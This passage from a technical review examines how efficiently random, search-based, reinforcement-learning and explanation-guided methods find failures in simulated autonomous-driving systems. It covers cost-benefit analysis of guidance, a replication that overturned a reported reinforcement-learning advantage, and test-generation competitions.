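| 0.1% | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 2,995 |

When 20% of random scenarios cause failures, guidance adds little to the search for a first failure. An evolutionary search that starts with 40 random scenarios would find about eight failures before guidance begins. When the rate is 0.1%, those 40 scenarios would include a failure only about 4% of the time, so the search needs to use near misses to find one.

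Random tests also give an unbiased estimate of how often the system fails across the chosen ranges. If 39 of 978 random drives fail, the estimated failure rate is 4%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. The share of failures in a guided search doesn't estimate this rate, because the search favours dangerous scenarios.

### Emergency braking: many more failures, few extra kinds

Klück and colleagues compared random testing with a genetic algorithm and with combinatorial testing on the two emergency-braking prototypes mentioned earlier. Like random testing, combinatorial testing does not use earlier results to choose new tests. It uses a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two (or three) parameters appears at least once. Suppose the car is slow or fast, the pedestrian comes from the left or right, and it is day or night. Four tests can cover every pair: slow-left-day,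 slow-right-night, fast-left-night and fast-right-day. If the system fails only when a fast car meets a pedestrian from the right at night, it passes all four tests. Covering every combination of three values would require all eight possible tests.

The researchers gave random testing, the genetic algorithm and pairwise testing about the same number of tests. They repeated the first two methods ten times, and the figures for those methods are averages. They distinguished five types of crash: hitting the vehicle ahead, and a frontal or side collision with a pedestrian coming from the right or the left. "Frontal" and "side" describe where on the pedestrian's body the car struck.

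| Method | Tests per run | Failing tests, system 1 | Failing tests, system 2 | Crash types found, system 1 | Crash types found, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 39 (4%) | 34 (3%) | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 837–1,024 | 198 (20%) | 397 (42%) | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Every pair | 978 | 36 (4%) | 77 (8%) | 4 | 5 |
| Every combination of three | 21,418 | 1,851 (9%) | 1,898 (9%) | 5 | 5 |

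The genetic algorithm found five times as many failing tests as random testing on the first system and almost twelve times as many on the second. Even its worst run found at least twice as many as the best random run. But it found only slightly more types of crash. Klück and colleagues suggest that, on the first system, the search concentrated on pedestrians coming from the right at the expense of those coming from the left. Parked cars could hide a pedestrian coming from the right, which made those crashes easy to find.

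Pairwise testing found more types of failure with the same number of tests, but this advantage depends on very few crashes. On the second system, just one of the 77 failures it found was a frontal collision with the pedestrian from the left. The researchers ran only one pairwise set, and a different set of 978 tests might have missed that crash.

The ten random runs on the second system, 9,780 tests in all, never produced this type of crash, while the three-way set produced it 286 times in 21,418 tests. At the same rate, random testing would have found about 130. The two methods must have drawn their scenarios very differently, even though they used the same parameters and ranges. One possible cause is that the researchers generated random combinations and then discarded the invalid ones, which can make some kinds of scenario rare. Calling a baseline "random" therefore doesn't fully describe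 how its scenarios were chosen.

### A reinforcement-learning advantage that disappeared

The searches described so far fix the whole scenario before the drive begins, but reinforcement learning can change it during the drive. A learning program, called the agent, observes the situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Over many drives, it learns which actions tend to bring high rewards.

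In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) combined reinforcement learning with many-objective search in a method called MORLOT. They used it to test TransFuser, a neural driving system that uses a camera and lidar. TransFuser was then the highest-ranked publicly available system on a CARLA leaderboard. To make TransFuser break six requirements, such as staying in its lane, not hitting the car ahead and reaching its destination in time, the agent could slightly change the throttle or steering of a car ahead, the movement of a pedestrian, or the weather and light at each time step.

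MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each estimating the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each action, it updates the table by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the next possible actions a′. The learning rate α was 0.01, and γ, the weight given to future rewards, was 0.9. For most requirements, the reward was 1/d, where d is the remaining distance to a violation, and one million for an actual violation. MORLOT keeps a separate table for each requirement. At each step, it follows the table of the unbroken requirement that has just earned the highest reward.

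The experiment covered a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each method had ten four-hour runs per route, and a drive took about five minutes. MORLOT found violations of significantly more requirements than random testing on all three routes. For a randomly picked pair of runs, one from each method, the chance that the MORLOT run violated more requirements was 91% to 99%, depending on the route and counting ties as half. The largest difference was in collisions with the car ahead, which MORLOT found in 22 of its 30 runs and random testing in none. Two other many-objective searches, FITEST and MOSA, did not beat random testing on any route.

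In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random testing with 20 runs per route. They found a setting in the published code that determined how collisions were recognised. By default, random testing counted a collision only if the calculated distance between the objects reached zero, but this distance was often slightly above zero when the simulator's collision sensor registered an impact. MORLOT's code set the distance to zero whenever the sensor registered an impact, so its collisions counted. Giamattei and colleagues therefore ran random testing both with the default setting and with sensor-registered impacts counted as collisions. The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour run.

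| Route | MORLOT | Random, with collision sensors | Random, with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When random testing used only distances, it matched the original results and again recorded no collisions with the car ahead. With the sensors, it caused an average of 1.5 such collisions per run on the straight road and 9.2 on the left turn, and its results did not differ significantly from MORLOT's on any route. FITEST and MOSA had also recorded no collisions with the car ahead in the original study, so the same setting may have affected them. The replication did not rerun them, so it is unclear how they compare with random testing on this task.

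MORLOT performed no better than chance for two main reasons. The first is that almost every moment needed a new row in its table. Each row represents a state made up of 19 numbers, including positions, speeds and accelerations, so two situations that differ slightly in one number occupy different rows. Even with only ten possible values per number, there would be 10¹⁹ states. A four-hour run fits about 48 drives of at most 2,500 steps each, or at most about 120,000 steps in total. Giamattei and colleagues found that the table kept growing almost in proportion to the number of steps, so the agent rarely returned to a state it had learned anything about.

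The rewards were the other problem. The reward for making TransFuser miss its destination was high at the start of every drive, whatever the agent did. The reward for hitting fixed objects such as traffic signs was also high on average, although TransFuser never hit one. Once MORLOT had found violations of the easier requirements, it tended to follow the table for fixed objects and wasted the rest of its time.

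Giamattei and colleagues then built an agent with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network that accepts continuous numbers and can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. They also gave the agent a single goal, a collision with the car ahead. Over 20 four-hour runs per route, it caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. Simplifying the goal was not enough by itself, because ordinary Q-learning with the same goal was still no better than random testing.

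The new agent mostly explored for about the first 50 minutes of each run, with results similar to random testing. On the straight road, it still found its first collision about an hour earlier than random testing on average. On the left turn, the reward for closeness taught the agent to steer the car ahead closer to TransFuser's car, but this rarely caused a collision. In random testing, the actions mostly cancelled out, so the car ahead kept going straight and hit an obstacle at the start of the bend. Its tail then stuck out into TransFuser's lane, and TransFuser hit it.

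### The yearly tool competitions

Since 2021, researchers have held competitions for tools that generate lane-keeping tests. *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, which had five entries. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) reports that in the 2023 and 2024 editions, each tool had three hours of real time per run to generate roads and simulate drives in BeamNG.tech, where one test typically takes 30 to 40 seconds. The tools tested DAVE-2 and BeamNG.AI, the simulator's built-in driver, which knows the shape of the whole road in advance.

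*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports large differences between tools. When testing BeamNG.AI, a tool called CRAG found an average of 43 failures per run and another, Spirale, found 0.8. The organisers ranked tools by the variety of failures they found. They described each failure by four features, such as the sharpest bend and the variation in steering, and divided each feature into ten intervals, which gives a map of 10,000 cells. Several failures in the same cell count only once.

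*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) combined this map with a second measure, which groups similar failures into clusters, to produce a diversity score from 0 to 1.

| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Diversity, BeamNG.AI | Failures, DAVE-2 | Diversity, DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 |

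OptAngle found about four times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as CRAG but finished last, because its failures were the least varied. CRAG won in both years. It uses combinatorial testing to choose the general layout of a road and search to choose the exact shape. Combining the two is consistent with the emergency-braking results, where each method found something the other missed.

Neither competition report includes a random generator, so the results show which guided tools did better but not whether guidance helped. Spirale's average of 0.8 failures is low enough that random testing might have beaten it. A random generator that produced 300 valid roads in three hours would match that average with a failure rate of just under 0.3%.

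A newer series of competitions does include a random baseline, but its tools select existing tests instead of generating new ones. In the 2025 edition, they chose from 32,580 lane-keeping tests that researchers had already simulated. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) reports that all five tools beat random selection. With the best tool, ITS4SDC, 80% of the selected tests failed, compared with 38% for random selection, and the simulation time per failure was 65 seconds instead of 156. Selection took about one second.

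These times leave out the time needed to collect the training data. The tools received 80% of each set of tests, or about 720 simulated drives for a set of average size, before choosing from the last 20%. At roughly a minute each, those drives take about 12 hours to simulate. A developer who tested an earlier version may already have them, but someone testing a new system would have to run them first.

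In the 2026 editions, the tools put the tests in order so that failures would come early. The score is the average percentage of faults detected,

APFD = 1 − (Σᵢ TFᵢ)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

where n is the number of tests, m is the number that fail and TFᵢ is the position of the i-th failing test. Random ordering averages 0.50. According to Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, the four new tools averaged between 0.62 and 0.80. The best, RoadFury, needed 52 seconds of simulation to reach its first failure, compared with 146 seconds for random ordering.

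Even a perfect order scores below 1, because only one failing test can run first. If m of n tests fail, the maximum score is 1 − m/(2n), or 0.81 at 2025's failure rate of 38%. RoadFury was therefore close to the maximum. Both years' tests came from the same published dataset, so some tools may have trained on roads that also appeared in the evaluation, and the scores may not carry over to other roads.

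Two tools were also unreliable. EagleSemble, one of the four tools, averaged 0.78 but returned a valid order for only 521 of 3,600 sets of tests. In the other 2026 contest, described in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026), the only entry succeeded on 5,941 of 41,600. Random ordering never failed, but the published averages leave out the tools' failures.

### What a fair comparison needs

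A limit on real time, as in the road-generation contests, covers both generating and simulating the tests. A limit on the number of tests leaves out the time spent choosing them and any difference in the length of the drives. This probably made little difference in the emergency-braking study, because a genetic algorithm takes little time to run, but it would favour a method that spends a minute choosing each test. The methods also need to run on the same hardware. Haq and colleagues used two kinds of computer but ran every method for a given route on the same kind.

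Repeating runs matters most for the guided methods, because their results vary more. On the second braking system, five of the ten genetic-algorithm runs found between 109 and 244 failures, and the other five found between 588 and 661. Random testing varied much less, from 18 to 49 failures. A single genetic-algorithm run could therefore have found anywhere from three to 19 times the random average.

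The comparison must also apply the same rules for valid scenarios and the same oracle to all methods. The competition software rejects invalid roads and does not count them as failures. In 2023, it rejected almost half the roads from one tool, WOGAN. If each tool applied its own rules, one that allowed impossibly sharp bends could easily win. The oracle can also change the results. In the MORLOT study, changing only how the program recognised collisions almost tripled the violations that random testing found on the left turn and increased them almost fivefold on the right turn.

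Counting distinct failures can change the ranking, as it did for OptAngle. The deep Q-network study counted collisions without separating them by cause. Most happened after the car ahead had hit an obstacle and blocked part of the lane, and on two routes the agent learned to make this happen repeatedly, so twice as many collisions may not mean twice as many problems to fix.

Finally, the system under test should not fail too easily. If 38% of random tests fail, even a perfect selector can find only 2.6 times as many failures per test, compared with 100 times as many if 1% fail. Haq and colleagues passed over most other systems on the CARLA leaderboard partly because even random search made them break many requirements. A system can also be too hard to break in the time available. In 2023, two of the six tools averaged fewer than one failure of DAVE-2 in three hours, too few to compare them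 reliably. The organisers can adjust the difficulty by changing the speed limit and the oracle. They let BeamNG.AI drive at up to 70 km/h and counted a failure only when more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. For DAVE-2, the limits were 25 km/h and 10%.

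## When does smarter guidance repay the computing time it costs?

Most of the searches described so far spend little time choosing each test. More elaborate guidance might analyse every camera image from the previous drive, which could take seconds or minutes. Such guidance saves time only if it reduces the number of tests needed to find a failure by a larger factor than it increases the time per test.

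Suppose an unguided tester needs n tests on average to find a failure, and each test takes c seconds. A failure then costs nc seconds. Guidance adds g seconds to every test but reduces the number of tests to n/r, so a failure now costs (n/r)(c + g) seconds. Guidance pays when

(n/r)(c + g) < nc, which simplifies to g/c < r − 1.

If a simulation takes 60 seconds and r is 1.3, guidance saves time overall when it takes less than 18 seconds per test. If the test is a single prediction that takes 10 milliseconds, guidance must take less than 40 milliseconds, even with an r of 5. A five-second analysis would therefore save time with the simulation but not with the prediction.

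| | Simulated drive | Single prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a test, c | 60 s | 0.01 s |
| Reduction in tests per failure, r | 1.3 | 5 |
| Longest guidance that pays | 18 s | 0.04 s |
| Smallest r that repays a 5-second analysis | 1.08 | 501 |
| Time per failure with a 5-second analysis | 17% shorter | 100 times longer |

Guidance speeds up the search by a factor of r/(1 + g/c), where r is the speed-up before counting guidance time, g is the time spent choosing each test, and c is the time spent running it. Longer tests therefore allow more time for guidance. Stocco gives examples of driving tests that take five to ten minutes. With an r of 1.3, guidance would save time overall if choosing each test took less than 90 seconds for a five-minute test, or 180 seconds for a ten-minute test.

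The rule assumes that guided and unguided drives last equally long. If a guided drive takes c′ seconds instead of c, guidance is worthwhile when r > (c′ + g)/c. The deadlock search STCLocker took about 71 seconds per test, compared with 57 for random scenarios, so it had to find at least 1.25 times as many deadlocks per test to break even. If only the time for choosing tests had increased, 1.10 times as many would have been enough. One-time computation, such as training a predictor, adds to the total and has to be spread over the whole campaign.

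The value of r also depends on what the tester counts. In the emergency-braking study by Klück and colleagues, the genetic algorithm's r on one system was about 5 if every failing test counted, but only about 1.2 if each type of crash counted once. If guidance took as long as the simulation, it would still be worth using for a tester who counts failing tests, but probably not for one who wants new types of crash.

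### Heatmaps of a network's attention

XMutant, the tool that produced misread digits in an earlier comparison, uses the same kind of guidance in model-level and system-level testing. Chen and colleagues used it to test networks that classify film reviews and handwritten digits, and to test DAVE-2 while it steered a simulated car. In each case, XMutant estimates which parts of the input most affected the network's output, then makes a change there.

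For an image, this estimate is a heatmap that scores each pixel's influence on the output. Researchers call the high-scoring areas the network's attention. If the lane markings score highly in a heatmap for DAVE-2, the steering angle depends strongly on them. The heatmap doesn't show whether the steering angle is correct.

The simplest score is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes as pixel xᵢ gets brighter. Raw gradients are noisy, and they can be close to zero for a pixel that matters, because the network's response may have levelled off. The experiments used four methods:

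- SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a series of scaled versions of the image, for example from black to full brightness. This also captures influence that has levelled off in the full image.
- Grad-CAM++ combines gradients from the network's last convolutional layer, which responds to larger patterns in the image, so its heatmaps show regions more than individual pixels.
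- LIME alters the input many times, runs the network on each version, and fits a simple model to the results.

LIME works without access to the network's internals, but it needs many extra predictions for each explanation. Chen and colleagues used it only for the film reviews. The other three methods need the network's gradients, which a supplier may not give to an outside tester.

### From heatmaps to a new road

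A single heatmap is of little use in a lane-keeping test because one drive produces hundreds of camera images and the tester changes the road, not the images. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the heatmaps.

1. XMutant generates a road from 12 control points, and DAVE-2 drives it in the Udacity simulator.
2. If the car stays on the road, XMutant computes a heatmap for every camera image.
3. It measures how much each heatmap Hₜ differs from the previous one. For images w pixels wide and h pixels high, the difference is ∇Hₜ = (1/wh) Σᵢⱼ |Hₜ₋₁(i, j) − Hₜ(i, j)|.
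4. It averages these differences over the section of road that follows each control point.
5. It draws one control point at random, with a probability proportional to the average for its section. With three sections averaging 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the probabilities would be 20%, 30% and 50%.
6. It shifts that point sideways by half the width of the road, and DAVE-2 drives the new road. The cycle repeats until the car leaves the road or the iterations run out.

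Chen and colleagues measured change because earlier work on a failure predictor called ThirdEye had linked rapidly changing heatmaps to poor driving. DAVE-2 therefore probably steered erratically in sections with a high average. Each section begins at its control point because they found in preliminary tests that moving a control point mostly affects the driving just after it.

They tried three ways to choose the direction of the shift: towards the side of the image with the higher average score, towards the side with the lower one, and at random. Combining each of these with each of three heatmap methods gave nine settings.

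XMutant has no fitness function. It keeps each altered road whether or not the car came closer to the edge, so that the experiment measures only the effect of choosing where to change the road. The baseline used the random changes from DeepJanus, which choose any control point and either direction with equal probability, and shifted the point by the same amount as XMutant.

### How much the heatmaps helped in lane keeping

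The researchers generated 60 roads and discarded five on which DAVE-2 failed before any change. They planned 30 iterations, though the published results extend to 40. The table shows the share of the remaining 55 roads that had failed by each point, for the baseline and two of the nine settings.

| Iterations | Random changes | Grad-CAM++, towards the higher score | SmoothGrad, towards the lower score |
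|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 36% | 31% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 60% |
| 15 | 65% | 95% | 76% |
| 20 | 75% | 95% | 82% |
| 30 | 84% | 95% | 89% |
| 40 | 95% | 95% | 89% |

After 15 iterations, the best guided setting had made 52 roads fail, compared with 36 for random changes. By 30 iterations, the lead had shrunk to 52 against 46, and by 40 it had disappeared. Guidance mainly helped the search find failures sooner, which is valuable when time is short.

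Chen and colleagues measure how quickly each setting finds failures by dividing the area under its curve of cumulative failures by the area under the curve for random changes. By this measure, the nine settings were 2 to 2.9 times as efficient as random changes after five iterations, but only 1.13 to 1.35 times as efficient after 30. The measure is based on iterations, not seconds, so it leaves out the time needed to compute the heatmaps.

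The published version of the paper adds that time. Heatmaps lengthened each lane-keeping iteration by 19% with SmoothGrad and 16% with the other two methods. Chen and colleagues then divide the efficiency by one plus this overhead, a calculation with the same form as the speed-up formula above. They get values from 1.68 to 2.41 using the figures for five iterations, when the lead was largest. The same calculation gives 0.95 to 1.16 after 30 iterations and 0.92 to 1.08 after 40, which would mean some settings lost time.

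These later values are too pessimistic because they use a ratio of areas in place of r. No method made more than 52 of the 55 roads fail, so the ratio moves towards 1 as both methods approach that limit. The break-even rule depends on the number of drives per failure, which can be estimated from the published curves. XMutant stops testing a road once it fails. If the baseline did the same, it ran roughly 720 drives in 30 iterations to make 46 roads fail, or 15.6 drives per failure. Grad-CAM++ with shifts towards the higher score needed about 430 drives for 52 failures, or 8.3 each. That makes r about 1.9, well above the 1.16 needed to break even. For the weakest setting, r is about 1.3 by the same estimate, slightly above the 1.19 it needed.

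Heatmaps therefore probably justified their extra computing time in this experiment, at least with Grad-CAM++. The evidence for the other methods is weaker. In the preprint, differences in speed were not significant at the 0.01 level in four of the nine settings: all three with Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad with shifts towards the lower score. All nine differences in failure rate were significant, but those tests seem to treat every iteration as a separate observation, even though the curves are cumulative and an early lead also shows up in every later point.

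The best of the nine settings was also chosen on the same 55 roads used to measure its advantage, so that advantage would probably be smaller on new roads.

### Why the direction of the shift did not matter

Using the heatmaps to choose between left and right shifts did not help. After 30 iterations, the efficiency with Grad-CAM++ was 1.32 for shifts towards the higher score, 1.35 for shifts towards the lower score and 1.32 for random shifts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty that accumulates during a drive and to flakiness, meaning that the same test can give different results when repeated, so a shift that makes the car fail in one run may not do so in the next.

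Flakiness may be only part of the explanation, because it would also have disturbed the choice of control point, and that choice did help. Two opposite rules for choosing the direction worked equally well, which suggests that comparing the left and right halves of the image provided little useful information. A tester who knows that the model depends heavily on the right half still doesn't know which way to bend the road.

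Chen and colleagues also compared the driving before and after 6,622 changes made with each method. Changes guided by heatmaps increased both the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road and how much it steered in the altered section. The median effect of random changes was close to zero. This supports the idea that heatmaps identify sections where DAVE-2 was already struggling.

However, the simulator also records the car's distance from the centre, which takes almost no extra computing time. A tester could change the road wherever the car strayed furthest, without computing heatmaps or having access to the network. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out such scores, so their experiment shows that heatmaps beat random choice but not that they beat this method. Someone who already uses distance from the centre would have to calculate r relative to that method, and r might be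 much closer to 1.

Some of the failures may also come from unrealistic roads. A valid road had to have different start and end points, fit within a square of 250 by 250 units, and contain no intersections. Chen and colleagues limited the curvature of the original roads but list no such limit for the altered ones. If the control points were 20 metres apart and the shift was four metres, one shift in a straight road would produce a bend with a radius of 20 metres, and a second in the same direction would reduce the radius to 10 metres. Such sharp bends may help explain why nearly every road eventually failed under either method.

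### Larger gains and tighter limits at model level

XMutant's largest gains were on digits. It describes a digit's outline by control points, much as it describes a road, and moves one of them. After 100 iterations, 44% of the digits were misread with SmoothGrad, compared with 6% with random changes, and efficiency was 7 times the baseline's. By 1,000 iterations, the efficiency advantage had fallen to 2.1 times.

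| Test | Guidance | Efficiency in iterations | Added time per iteration | Efficiency after overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | SmoothGrad, towards high attention | 7.00 | 87% | 3.74 |
| Digits | Grad-CAM++, random direction | 1.03 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Film reviews | Integrated Gradients | 3.05 | 147% | 1.23 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 2.82 | 23,663% | 0.01 |
| Lane keeping | Grad-CAM++, random direction | 2.80 | 16% | 2.41 |

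Chen and colleagues chose these early figures for each task, so the figures are not estimates of the gain over a whole campaign. Even so, the overhead matters much more at model level. Heatmaps almost double the time per digit, and a gain of a few per cent cannot make up for that. With the overhead counted, three of the nine digit settings were slower than random changes.

The direction of the change mattered much more for digits than for lane keeping. After 200 iterations with SmoothGrad, moving a control point towards the centre of the nearby high-attention area made 77% of the digits fail. Moving it in a random direction made only 24% fail, not far above the baseline's 15%. Direction probably mattered more for digits because a digit's heatmap describes the same pixels that the next change will alter. On a road, one change affects a long sequence of images, which also depend on how the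 car steers, so the old heatmaps quickly become out of date.

Stocco sums up XMutant's results as 200% more failures and up to seven times the speed. The first figure comes from tests on film reviews and the second from tests on digits. For lane keeping, Chen and colleagues report 27% more failing roads, which matches the best settings' lead after 20 iterations. That lead was about 44% after 15 iterations.

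The digit failures also need to be corrected for validity, because if the changes turn a 3 into an 8, a network that reads it as an 8 is right. Ten people judged samples of the misread digits. After about 300 iterations, roughly 90% still looked like digits, but only about 70% still looked like the original digit. The random changes did worse on both counts, so removing the invalid failures would probably increase XMutant's lead.

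LIME made film-review tests take about 240 times as long, but it found failures less than three times as efficiently. To break even, it would need to be about 238 times as efficient (r ≈ 238). A slow explanation method can be worthwhile before a simulated drive, but only if the drive needs very few explanations. A 60-second drive at 20 images per second produces 1,200 images. With one heatmap per image, the 18-second limit from the first example allows only 15 milliseconds per heatmap. At five seconds each, the heatmaps would take 100 minutes.

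A tester can shorten this computation by producing heatmaps for fewer images, or for several images at once on a graphics card. The 55 roads do not depend on each other, so one processor could also compute the heatmaps for one road while the simulator runs the next. If the computer has enough spare capacity, this could add almost no waiting time.

### Near misses as guidance

The positions and speeds recorded during a drive without failures can also show where the next failure might be. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a tool called Foresee that looks for near misses in this record and repeats only those moments with small changes. Foresee needs no images, gradients or other information from inside the driving system.

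Foresee first finds other vehicles that came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and pedestrians who came within 50 metres, and checks which of these crossed its path. For those that didn't, it makes small changes to the ego vehicle's recorded speed and rate of turning, and calculates whether any of the resulting paths would pass within two metres of the other vehicle or pedestrian. It then ranks the encounters by risk, placing those with pedestrians crossing close to the ego vehicle highest.

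For each of the riskiest encounters, Foresee extracts a clip that starts three or five seconds before the vehicles are closest and ends the same length of time after. It restarts the simulation at the beginning of the clip, with the vehicles in their recorded positions. It then runs four variants of each clip, changing a nearby vehicle to a different model, such as a faster one, or giving the closest vehicle a random steering angle.

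This improves both sides of the break-even rule, because the tests become shorter and more likely to fail. The ten-second clips took 30 seconds to run on average, partly because vehicles got stuck or waited at traffic lights. A full route can take several minutes. If it takes three, a clip takes a sixth as long, so clips could save time even if each were somewhat less likely to fail than a full route. The tester needs a set of passing drives first, so the method is especially useful after a campaign that has already produced many of them.

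To measure how much choosing the right moment helps, Naziri and Stocco compared Foresee with clips from random points in the same drives. A third method used SelfOracle, which trains an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress and reconstruct images from ordinary driving. A large reconstruction error means an image is unfamiliar and therefore possibly risky. They tested two end-to-end driving systems in CARLA, TransFuser and InterFuser, with up to four clips per drive. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions with ten-second clips.

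| Choice of moment | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 |

All three methods ran the same number of variants, so r relative to random moments is about 2.9 for InterFuser and 1.4 for TransFuser. At 30 seconds per clip, Foresee could spend up to 56 seconds per test choosing a moment for InterFuser, and 11 for TransFuser, before losing its advantage over random moments. It probably takes far less, because it only does arithmetic on recorded positions and speeds. Unlike the XMutant study, this one also plotted failures against time in seconds, and Foresee found more failures in the same time. The TransFuser result is less certain, because the standardised difference from random moments was very small and there were only three repetitions.

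Ranking road users by risk was worth the extra calculation. When Naziri and Stocco instead listed nearby road users in order of appearance, collisions per chosen moment fell from 0.34 to 0.09 for InterFuser and from 0.16 to 0.09 for TransFuser. The list found more TransFuser collisions in total, 34 against 28, but needed more than twice as many clips. Ranking by distance alone would have been a stronger comparison.

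Foresee saves time but misses some failures. For InterFuser, the researchers also made a clip around every second of every drive, which found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, or about 40% as many in about 10% of the time. That is enough for a developer who wants an early list of problems, but someone who wants to know whether a system still has any failures of this kind would need to search further.

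Foresee also caused collisions on routes where DriveFuzz, an existing search tool that changes whole scenarios, had found none. DriveFuzz found 33 failures of InterFuser in two rounds, and Foresee added 31 from the drives that still passed. For TransFuser, DriveFuzz found 37 and Foresee added 17. These results show that the two methods complement each other, but not that Foresee was the better use of the extra time, because DriveFuzz was not run for the same extra time.

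Naziri and Stocco describe the changes as small, but the random steering angle could take any value the simulator accepts, from fully left to fully right. Most of the collisions were sideways impacts with other vehicles. Some may have happened because another car swerved into the ego vehicle, leaving it no time to react, and removing these crashes could change r.

### Uncertainty and neuron coverage

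A network's uncertainty is another possible signal. A common way to estimate it is to make several predictions for the same image, either with different networks or with random parts of one network switched off, and measure how much the predictions differ. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) studies uncertainty as a predictor of unsafe driving. SelfOracle's success with InterFuser suggests that a signal designed to predict failures can also help choose tests.

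The extra computing time grows with the number of predictions. If each prediction takes 10 milliseconds, making ten extra predictions for each of 1,200 images adds two minutes. For a 60-second simulation, r would then have to exceed 3. A small network that takes one millisecond per prediction would reduce the extra time to 12 seconds, and r would only have to exceed 1.2. Computing the ten predictions together on a graphics card could reduce the time further.

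Neuron coverage, which guided the early image generators, can take a lot of computing time to measure, even in a simulator. Pham and colleagues used it to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, in the LGSVL simulator. Their tool, SimsV, adds, removes or moves obstacles and keeps a new scene if it activates neurons that the previous scene did not. Recording the neurons took so long that the researchers had to slow the simulator to one simulated second per five real seconds. Otherwise, Apollo would have skipped some sensor data and missed obstacles for that reason alone.

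If the simulator would otherwise have run in real time, recording coverage added four seconds to each simulated second, so r would have to exceed 5 if the drive were the only work. But each test simulated only five seconds of driving, and 300 tests took eight hours, or 96 seconds each. Most of that time must have gone to other work, such as setting up the scene. Recording coverage added about 20 seconds to a test that would otherwise have taken 76, so an r of about 1.3 would have been enough.

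The larger problem is that scenes chosen for neuron coverage did not contain more obstacles that Apollo failed to detect, which were the failures the researchers wanted. These scenes mostly had obstacles to the left of the car, whereas a search that directly rewarded missed detections spread them around the car. In all, 1,200 tests led to 11 bad outcomes, including eight collisions. Given this and the weak link between coverage and steering in the earlier DeepTest results, there is little reason to spend computing time on neuron coverage when the simulator can report missed obstacles directly.

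### Choosing guidance before its benefit is known

A developer usually knows g and c after a few runs but has to guess r. Suppose random testing finds 20 failures and guided testing finds 26 in the same number of drives. The estimate of r is 1.3, but if failures are rare and independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 2.3. To show that r is above the 1.08 needed to justify a five-second analysis, the developer would need about 200 failures from random testing and 260 from guided testing. At a failure rate of 4%, the random testing alone would require 5,000 tests, which would take more than 80 hours if each were a one-minute drive, or 50 seconds if each were a 10-millisecond prediction.

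For slow simulations, it can therefore make sense to try fast guidance without first measuring its benefit. If a five-second analysis is useless (r = 1), a campaign with 60-second drives takes 8% longer. If r is 1.3, it takes 17% less time. If each test were a 10-millisecond prediction instead of a drive, the same useless analysis would make the campaign about 500 times as long.

Guidance can also do harm, because r can be below 1. The deep Q-network, for instance, did worse than random testing on the left turn because its reward was a poor guide to collisions, and reducing its computing time would not have fixed that. A developer can limit such losses by reserving, say, a quarter of the drives for random tests. These would still find about a quarter of the failures that a fully random campaign would, and they provide the comparison needed to estimate r for the next version of the system.

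## Can predictions or simpler simulators replace some of the simulations?

Guidance helps testers choose which scenario to simulate next, but on its own it still requires a full drive for each one. Testers can avoid some of these drives by predicting results from earlier runs, using a simpler simulator, or leaving out tests that will probably pass. Each shortcut gives some wrong results, and most need training data from a batch of slow, full drives before they save any time.

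### Predicting a result from earlier runs

A surrogate model is a learned model that predicts a simulation's result, usually the fitness score, from the scenario's parameters, with less computation than running the simulation. In the braking example, the straight line through the gaps at 13 and 15 m/s is a simple surrogate. If its predictions are typically within a metre of the simulated gap, the tester can accept a pass wherever the line predicts a gap of more than one metre, and a failure wherever it predicts less than minus one metre. The tester then only needs to simulate speeds between about 16.1 and 17.0 m/s.

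Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, use a surrogate model to skip some simulations when testing systems with many inputs. The surrogate predicts a test's score, and a score of zero or more is a pass. They train it on 80% of the tests run so far and measure its mean absolute error on the other 20%. They skip a test if every score within that error of the prediction gives the same verdict. For example, if the error is 2 and the predicted score is 8, the true score probably lies between 6 and 10, so they record a pass without running the test. If the predicted score is −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both passes and failures, so they run the test, add the result to the training data and retrain the surrogate. They train seven kinds of surrogate and use whichever currently has the lowest error.

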